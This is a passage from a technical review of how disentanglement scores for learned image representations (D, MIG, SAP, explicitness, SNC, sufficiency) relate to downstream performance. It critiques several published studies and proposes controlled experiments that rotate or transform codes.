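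They found no reliable relationship, whether they used logistic regression or boosted trees. The main exception was Shapes3D, where encoders with a higher D or MIG were more efficient under boosted trees. Cars3D showed the same tendency, but more weakly.

The missing-factor explanation predicts this pattern, in which disentanglement scores correlate with accuracy but not with efficiency. Suppose that in the example above, a classifier predicts each factor in the code with 60% accuracy after 100 examples and 100% after 10,000. The encoder that keeps all five factors has a statistical efficiency of 0.60. The encoder that keeps three has accuracies of 40% and 64%, so its efficiency is 0.63. Its final accuracy is much lower, but its efficiency is almost the same.

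Statistical efficiency, the accuracy with 100 examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000, is a poor measure of how quickly a model learns. Suppose one code gives accuracies of 60% and 90% at those sizes, and another gives 20% and 22%. The first is far better at both sizes, but its efficiency is 0.67 and the second one's is 0.91. In the study by Locatello and colleagues, some AnnealedVAE encoders on Scream-dSprites had a high statistical efficiency because their accuracy was low with any number of examples. The researchers point this out, and also say that their ratio differs from the usual definition of sample complexity.

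Disentanglement looks more useful when accuracies are compared directly. When Locatello and colleagues split the encoders into three groups by D or by MIG, the groups with higher scores tended to be more accurate with boosted trees and 100 examples. Someone with only 100 labels who wants to use trees should care about this accuracy, not the ratio. The higher accuracy still doesn't prove that disentanglement helped, because the groups with higher scores may also have had more informative codes.

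The encoders limit what the null result can show. Locatello and colleagues caution that their training methods didn't reliably produce disentangled codes, and that the outcome might change with methods that use labels. They also prove that unsupervised methods can't reliably produce such codes without further assumptions. For any disentangled code of independent factors, there is a completely entangled alternative that explains the images equally well, so the images alone can't determine which is right. They add that disentanglement is more likely to help with tasks that depend on how a code stores its information, such as abstract visual reasoning, than with predicting factors one by one.

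### How the estimator changes the factor-code matrix

The choice of estimator doesn't explain the correlation with downstream accuracy, but it affects which encoders look disentangled. Locatello and colleagues compared two Shapes3D encoders, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, by varying one code dimension at a time and inspecting the resulting images. The two looked about equally disentangled, but the FactorVAE had a higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33) and the DIP-VAE-I had a higher D (0.94 against 0.77). MIG and D differ in both the estimator and the summary, so we can't tell from these scores alone which causes the disagreement.

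Locatello and colleagues therefore separated the two steps. For each encoder, they computed one factor-code matrix from the importances of boosted trees, one from binned mutual information and one from the accuracy of linear SVMs. They then applied the summaries used in D, C, MIG, SAP and Modularity to each matrix.

With the matrix held fixed, the summaries used in MIG, SAP and C ranked the encoders similarly, and the summary used in D agreed with them less. This is expected, because MIG and SAP measure completeness more than disentanglement. The standard MIG and SAP scores correlate with each other less than their definitions would suggest, and Locatello and colleagues attribute this to the matrices the scores are computed from.

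Changing the matrix while keeping the same summary generally changed the ranking of the encoders, though how much depended on the data set. Which factors an encoder appeared to mix also depended on the matrix. For the Shapes3D encoder with the highest D, the most entangled factors were the object's colour and size according to the trees, but the viewing angle and wall colour according to mutual information. On dSprites and Color-dSprites, some pairs of factors were entangled according to every matrix.

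The SVM matrix differed most from the other two. In one encoder examined closely, the trees and mutual information agreed on the largest entries, while the SVM matrix agreed with them on only some of these and had a long tail of smaller entries. Locatello and colleagues suspect spurious correlations and optimisation problems, since each SVM has to predict a factor from a single dimension. There may also be a simpler reason. If the entries are plain accuracies, an SVM given a useless dimension can still score about one third on the three shapes in dSprites by guessing.

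A long tail of small matrix entries affects D far more than it affects MIG or SAP. Suppose five dimensions encode five factors, and the matrix has 1 for each dimension's own factor and 0.1 everywhere else. The gap between the largest and second-largest entries, which MIG and SAP use, is 0.9 for every factor, close to the ideal of 1. D drops to 0.38 because it uses the entropy of the whole row. This probably explains why the summaries behind MIG and SAP were more robust to a change of matrix in the study than the one behind D. Modularity, which also uses whole rows, was sensitive as well.

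Locatello and colleagues nonetheless recommend the summary used for D, computed from boosted trees or mutual information, and ideally from both. This is sensible if the goal is to measure disentanglement in the strict sense rather than completeness.

One could also use the recombined scores to test directly whether the link is an artefact. This would mean computing the same summary from the SVM, tree and mutual-information matrices of the same encoders, then checking whether the SVM version correlates more strongly with downstream accuracy. Locatello and colleagues had everything they needed for this test, but they discuss downstream accuracy only for the standard scores.

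### Raw pixels with a high disentanglement score

The estimator has an even larger effect on codes with many dimensions. Eastwood and colleagues computed D for the same codes with three kinds of probe. These are the values on MPI3D:

| Code | MLP | Fourier features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
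| VAE | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet features | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

For the codes with at most ten dimensions, the choice of probe changes D by 0.07 or less. For the raw pixels, D is 0.22 with an MLP and 0.84 with a random forest. The pixels therefore appear more than twice as disentangled as the code of a β-VAE when the probe is a random forest, but only half as disentangled when it is an MLP.

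The forest probably gets this result because it can use different pixels for different factors. A few pixels in a corner may be enough to identify the background colour, and others may reveal the camera height. Each of these pixels is then important for only one factor. The pixels the forest doesn't use hardly count towards D. The score is literally correct, since the pixels the forest relies on are specialised. But a pixel near the robotic arm changes with the arm's position, the object's colour and several other factors, so few people would call the image a disentangled code.

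Part of the gap may come from how importance was measured rather than from the probe. Eastwood and colleagues took the forest's importances from its splits and used SAGE for the other two probes. But the values for the pixels still differ by 0.15 between the MLP and the Fourier features, which both use SAGE.

On Cars3D, the pixels have a higher D than the β-VAE under all three probes (0.53 versus 0.20 with the forest, 0.39 versus 0.27 with the MLP, and 0.32 versus 0.31 with Fourier features). Replacing a linear estimator with a flexible one therefore doesn't make D trustworthy. Linear models also don't seem to be the reason D correlates highly with downstream performance. Eastwood and colleagues tested 30 encoders and found a correlation of only 0.15 when MLPs were used to compute D and linear models were used for the downstream tasks, but 0.80 when random forests were used for both.

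## Later tests of what predicts downstream performance

Locatello and colleagues' downstream task was to predict the generative factors one by one. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) designed a task that needs several factors at once.

### Visual puzzles

Their puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver must choose the missing picture from six candidates. One to three factors, such as wall colour and object shape, stay constant within every row. The solver must identify these factors from the two complete rows, then find the candidate that keeps them constant in the third row.

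The pictures came from Shapes3D and from a version of dSprites with added colours and no rotation. The researchers trained 360 VAE encoders with ten-dimensional codes, froze them, and trained ten reasoning networks on the codes of each. The reasoning network, a Wild Relation Network (WReN), compares every pair among the codes of the eight given pictures and one candidate:

$$\text{score} = f\Big(\sum_{i<j} g(c_i, c_j)\Big)$$

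Here $c_i$ is the whole code of picture $i$, and $f$ and $g$ are MLPs. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

Each training step used 32 new puzzles, so longer training also meant more data. Up to 20,000 steps (640,000 puzzles), the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles, D somewhat less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. By 100,000 steps, none of these scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted it much better. Van Steenkiste and colleagues conclude that disentangled codes let a network learn from fewer examples, although "fewer" here can still mean hundreds of thousands.

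*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of related images. Encoders with a lower training loss gave better accuracy on the puzzles, but again only when the reasoning network was trained on few examples.

The FactorVAE score, the best predictor in the 2019 study, uses a majority vote instead of a linear model. But it drops when a code lacks a factor, so missing information could still explain part of the correlation. To rule this out, the researchers argue that the encoders differed mainly in how they arranged the information, since the reconstructions were mostly good. Reconstruction error is a crude check, because a small square and a small ellipse differ by only a few pixels, yet that difference can determine the answer to a puzzle. The researchers also mention that shape seemed hard to disentangle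 on dSprites.

They raised a version of the linear-model worry themselves, asking whether the earlier correlations with factor prediction were "driven by the explicitness captured in the scores", meaning how easily a simple model can predict the factors from a code. They measured how well logistic regression predicted the factors from each code, but only as a sanity check, and didn't hold it constant.

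### Linear accuracy as the better predictor

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They trained 360 VAEs, and they trained another 360 encoders with BYOL, a method that trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image. Nothing in BYOL encourages disentanglement. For each VAE and each BYOL encoder, they then trained five WReNs and five Transformers on the puzzles for 10,000 steps each, which made 7,200 reasoning networks in all.

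The best BYOL encoders slightly outperformed the best VAEs. With WReN, BYOL reached 87.1% on Shapes3D against 84.8% for the VAEs, and 72.2% on dSprites against 68.7%. The BYOL codes were much less disentangled, scoring 0.13 on MED, a variant of D computed from mutual information, against 0.60 and 0.29 for the VAEs. A high disentanglement score is therefore not necessary for good results on this task. The comparison is uneven, however, because the BYOL codes had 32 to 256 dimensions and the VAE codes had only ten.

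Nai and colleagues measured informativeness with two linear probes, a logistic regression and a linear regression, each trained on 10,000 codes. The table shows rank correlations with WReN's accuracy for the VAEs on Shapes3D. To get the adjusted values, they took each encoder's score and subtracted the average score of the five encoders closest to it in logistic regression accuracy.

| Score | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps, adjusted | 10,000 steps, adjusted |
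|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression accuracy | 0.57 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Linear regression | 0.32 | 0.71 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| BetaVAE score | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| D (boosted trees) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.08 |

After 10,000 steps, logistic regression accuracy is clearly the best predictor, and disentanglement adds almost nothing once that accuracy is held constant. After 1,000 steps, logistic regression accuracy and the FactorVAE score predict performance equally well, and several adjusted correlations lie between 0.2 and 0.3. With 180 encoders, chance would rarely produce a correlation larger than 0.15. Nai and colleagues call this early advantage marginal, but early training is when disentanglement is supposed to help.

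For the BYOL encoders, the disentanglement scores SAP and MIG were negatively correlated with WReN's accuracy at 1,000 steps (−0.70 and −0.59), while the linear regression score had a correlation of 0.91. Code size may explain some of this. A larger code can spread a factor over more dimensions, which lowers SAP and MIG, and it also gives a linear probe more inputs.

Locatello and colleagues suspected that linear estimators had made disentanglement look useful. Nai and colleagues instead use a linear model to measure informativeness, the rival predictor, so their score mixes total information with ease of linear extraction. In the appendix to *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, they replaced the linear probes with MLPs. Nearly all the VAEs then scored high, and the correlation between informativeness and accuracy on the puzzles became much weaker. They treat that correlation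 as falsely low and prefer the linear probe. A more natural reading is that these encoders hardly differed in total information about the factors, and that the differences in ease of extraction mattered. On this reading, the study shows that linear readability predicts accuracy better than disentanglement does, but it doesn't show that total information is the better predictor.

One-versus-rest logistic regression, the linear probe used in the 2019 study, gave lower accuracies and weaker correlations than a multinomial model. One-versus-rest probes have low accuracy on codes that store an ordered factor in one dimension, as disentangled codes do. The 2019 study therefore probably underestimated how well linear readability predicts accuracy.

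Holding linear accuracy constant may also hide some of the benefit of disentanglement. If separating the factors makes them easier to read linearly, and this helps the reasoning network, the adjustment removes that benefit. The adjusted correlations therefore test only whether giving each factor its own dimension helps when the factors are already equally easy to read linearly. There is little reason to expect it to help WReN or the Transformer, because both begin by computing weighted sums of the code's dimensions and can undo a linear mixture in that step.

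The appendix reports an even stronger result on fairness, but much of it follows from the set-up. The task is to predict one factor $y$ while ignoring another factor $s$, and the unfairness of the predictions $\hat{y}$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat{y}),\, p(\hat{y} \mid s)\big)$$

where TV is the total variation distance between two distributions and $|S|$ is the number of values $s$ can take. Unfairness had a correlation of −0.96 with logistic regression accuracy among the VAEs and −0.97 among the BYOL encoders. But the predictions themselves came from a logistic regression trained on 10,000 examples, as the informativeness score did. The factors in Shapes3D are independent, so a classifier that predicts $y$ perfectly is automatically fair by this measure. The correlation mostly shows that an accurate logistic regression is accurate.

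### Explicitness and 14 synthetic tasks

Eastwood and colleagues tested their explicitness score E, which measures how little probe capacity a code requires, against D, C and I. They used 30 encoders trained on MPI3D: autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs, with codes of 10 or 50 dimensions and five random seeds each. Seven tasks were to predict a randomly weighted sum of the factors, and seven were to predict whether a given factor was above its median. They solved every task with a low-capacity model, either linear or a random forest with trees at most ten splits deep. They computed the scores with MLP probes for the linear tasks and with random forests for the forest tasks.

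| Score | Linear tasks, Pearson | Linear tasks, rank | Forest tasks, Pearson | Forest tasks, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| I | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The value of 0.28 for C is probably a misprint. The p-value printed beside it is 0.9, which for 30 encoders corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02, and the separate correlations for the two types of task are 0.04 and 0.00.

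The correlation of 0.96 looks like strong support for E, but the design makes a high value very likely. Consider the weighted sums. If $\hat{z}$ is the best linear prediction of the factors from a code, then the best linear prediction of $y = \sum_k m_k z_k$ is $\sum_k m_k \hat{z}_k$. The error on the task is therefore a weighted sum of the linear probe's errors on the factors, $e_k = z_k - \hat{z}_k$. The weights $m_k$ are uniform between 0 and 1, so the squared error, averaged over many such tasks, is

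$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_k \mathbb{E}[e_k^2] + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \neq k} \mathbb{E}[e_j e_k]$$

If the errors on different factors are uncorrelated, this is one third of the linear probe's total squared error on the factors. Performance on the tasks therefore provides almost no information beyond the linear probe's error. E is computed from a loss-capacity curve that starts with a linear probe. Among encoders with a similar best loss, a lower loss at the start of the curve means a higher E. Both quantities therefore depend largely on how well a linear probe predicts the factors.

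The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative to E, the linear probe's own score, which might well predict performance on the linear tasks as well as E does with far less computation. The I score predicted performance less well than E partly because it came from the largest probes, which the tasks didn't allow.

Mixing two code sizes probably raises the correlation further, because larger codes tend to do better on both E and linear tasks. If the encoders form two clusters by size, the correlation mostly reflects the gap between the clusters. The 30 encoders also come from only six configurations, so the reported p-value of about $10^{-17}$ overstates the evidence.

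With forests, D predicted downstream performance about as well as E, and slightly better by rank. Shallow trees, like the boosted trees in Locatello's results, perform better when a factor is encoded in its own dimension.

### New combinations of familiar features

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, tested encoders on kinds of images absent from their training data, which none of these earlier tasks did. They removed every image with a certain combination of shape and size and trained an encoder on the rest. They then trained an MLP or a linear classifier on the codes and tested it on the removed images. If a code stores shape and size separately, the classifier should still work on the new combination, because the training images included that shape and that size in other combinations.

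On dSprites and MPI3D, classifiers using the encoders' codes almost never identified shape and size together better than chance, although they did well on random test images. Linear classifiers usually did even worse than MLPs. Mahon and colleagues take this as evidence that the MLPs' failures did not come from learning spurious links between shape and size. The linear classifiers could also have done worse simply because the codes store shape nonlinearly.

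They propose two new scores, both of which first assign a different code dimension to each factor. Single-neuron classification (SNC) is the accuracy of predicting a factor from its own dimension alone. Neuron knockout is the accuracy an MLP loses when it can't use that dimension. On Shapes3D, the correlations with accuracy on new combinations were:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 |
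| C | 0.82 |
| MIG | 0.80 |
| I (boosted trees) | 0.74 |
| SAP | 0.73 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.71 |
| D | 0.47 |

These results favour completeness over disentanglement in the strict sense. The three scores that best predict downstream performance all depend on whether a single dimension captures a factor, and D predicts it less well than informativeness does.

The detailed results make the evidence look weaker. In the following values for Shapes3D, the first three columns of numbers are averages over all factors on ordinary test images. The last three are an MLP's results on new combinations, where 0 is no better than guessing.

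| Encoder | SNC | Linear | MLP | New: shape | New: size | New: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 33.0 | 67.7 | 14.8 |
| β-TCVAE | 20.1 | 76.3 | 99.9 | 29.4 | 77.5 | 17.7 |
| FactorVAE | 16.9 | 65.2 | 98.1 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| PartedVAE | 43.8 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| PartedVAE with some labels | 68.3 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| WeakDE | 15.4 | 73.3 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

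The encoder with the highest SNC ranks first in the last column, even though it has the lowest MLP accuracy on ordinary images. This would be expected if disentanglement mattered more than total information. Across the six encoders, the rank correlation with the last column is 0.94 for SNC and 0.03 for the linear probe. But ranking the encoders by size alone puts the β-VAE and β-TCVAE at the top and changes the correlations to 0.49 for SNC and 0.71 for the linear probe.

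PartedVAE with labels also has a score in the last column that is hard to explain. It does no better than guessing on shape, which has four possible values, yet it scores 30.3 on shape and size together. A classifier that gets both right must get the shape right, so the two scores can't come from the same predictions. SNC's superiority needs to be confirmed on another data set before anyone relies on it.

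### Control of a robot

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment with a downstream task that involves more than classification. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, they trained 240 VAEs on simulated images of a robotic finger and a cube. They then trained 11,520 policies on the frozen ten-dimensional codes by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. The policies had to touch the cube or push it to a target. Policy training used cubes of only four colours, and the tests included new colours, a sphere instead of the cube, and the real robot.

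Disentanglement was only weakly linked to performance, and the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for informativeness. They measured informativeness with MLP probes, so this result, unlike that of Nai and colleagues, doesn't depend on a linear model. The policies were also MLPs, with two hidden layers, so they could combine code dimensions freely.

The best predictor of a policy's performance under changed conditions was the error of a probe tested under similar changes. The researchers trained an MLP to predict the factors from images with some cube colours and measured its error on images with other colours. This took roughly a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube, so it is a practical way to choose an encoder.

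The task may have given disentanglement little chance to help. The images vary in seven factors: three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, orientation and colour. But the policies received the joint angles directly as numbers, and they needed little from the code except the cube's position to touch the cube. An encoder that mixed colour with a joint angle would get a lower D without making the task any harder.

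### Dependent factors and discrete codes

Factors are independent in the standard data sets but rarely in real images. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, evaluated 36 encoders on each of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D after introducing correlations between one or more pairs of factors. The downstream model, a random forest trained on 1,000 examples, could use only one dimension of the code to predict each factor.

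Their score, sufficiency, is the share of a factor's entropy that the best single dimension captures, averaged over factors:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max_i \frac{I(c_i; z_j)}{H(z_j)}$$

Of the scores, sufficiency correlated most strongly with accuracy when the factors were independent. When the factors were dependent, its correlation stayed the same, while those of the other scores dropped sharply.

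MIG has trouble because it is sufficiency minus the share of information about a factor that the second-best dimension captures. Suppose two yes-or-no factors agree 90% of the time, and a code stores each exactly in its own dimension. The dimension for one factor then also carries 0.53 bits about the other, so MIG falls from 1 to 0.47. Sufficiency stays at 1, and a forest can still predict each factor perfectly from one dimension.

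The success of sufficiency is less informative than it looks, because the task and the score have the same restriction. A forest that can use only one dimension per factor must do well when one dimension carries the information, which is what sufficiency measures. A code that spreads a factor over two dimensions would do badly here even if an ordinary forest could easily predict the factor from it. The result is relevant to someone who wants to inspect or control single dimensions, but not to someone who will feed the whole code into another model.

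Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, changed the encoder instead, restricting each dimension of the code to a set of evenly spaced values. In an ordinary VAE, two dimensions with equal variance can rotate into each other without affecting the penalty on the code's distribution, so training does little to align factors with dimensions. With evenly spaced values, the possible codes form a grid, and only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees map the grid onto itself. Without any further penalty, this change raised the median MIG on five of six data sets, by 104% on MPI3D and by 336% on dSprites.

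They also compared six disentanglement scores with sample efficiency, and found that only a high MIG was reliably associated with higher efficiency on all six data sets. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable relationship for any score. However, both studies measured efficiency by the same ratio of accuracies, which can be high even for a code whose accuracy is low with any number of examples.

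### How to isolate the effect of the probe

All of these studies compare encoders that differ in several ways at once. An experiment could avoid this by taking one trained encoder with a fairly disentangled code and altering the code directly:

| Change to the code | Total information | Linear probe's score | D from trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate it | Same | Same | Lower |
| Cube each dimension | Same | Usually lower | Same |
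| Add a little noise | Lower | Lower | Nearly the same |

The researcher would then train the same downstream models on every version. If accuracy falls after the rotation, it matters whether each factor has its own dimension, and if it falls after the cubing, linear readability matters. Neither change affects total information, so lost information can't explain a drop in accuracy.

Theory already predicts the result for some models. Cubing the codes does not change where a tree can split the training data, but rotating them should hurt a shallow tree. Cubing can affect an MLP, but rotation does not change its average performance if its initial weights come from a normal distribution with equal variances and it is trained by plain gradient descent. This is because every set of initial weights is as likely as its rotated counterpart. The reasoning networks in the puzzle studies were trained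 with Adam, which scales the update of each weight separately, so the symmetry was only approximate. Rotating the codes would show whether the early advantage that remained after Nai and colleagues' adjustment came from the alignment of factors with dimensions or from some other difference between the encoders.

Tests also need to vary the probe used to compute the score independently of the model that solves the task. If D predicts accuracy only when the probe and the task model are of the same kind, the correlation reflects which codes suit that kind of model. Eastwood and colleagues changed the probe and the task model together, so it isn't clear which change raised the correlation for D. They computed D with both kinds of probe and solved the tasks with both kinds of model for the same 30 encoders, so they could calculate the correlations for the two mismatched pairs without training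 anything new.
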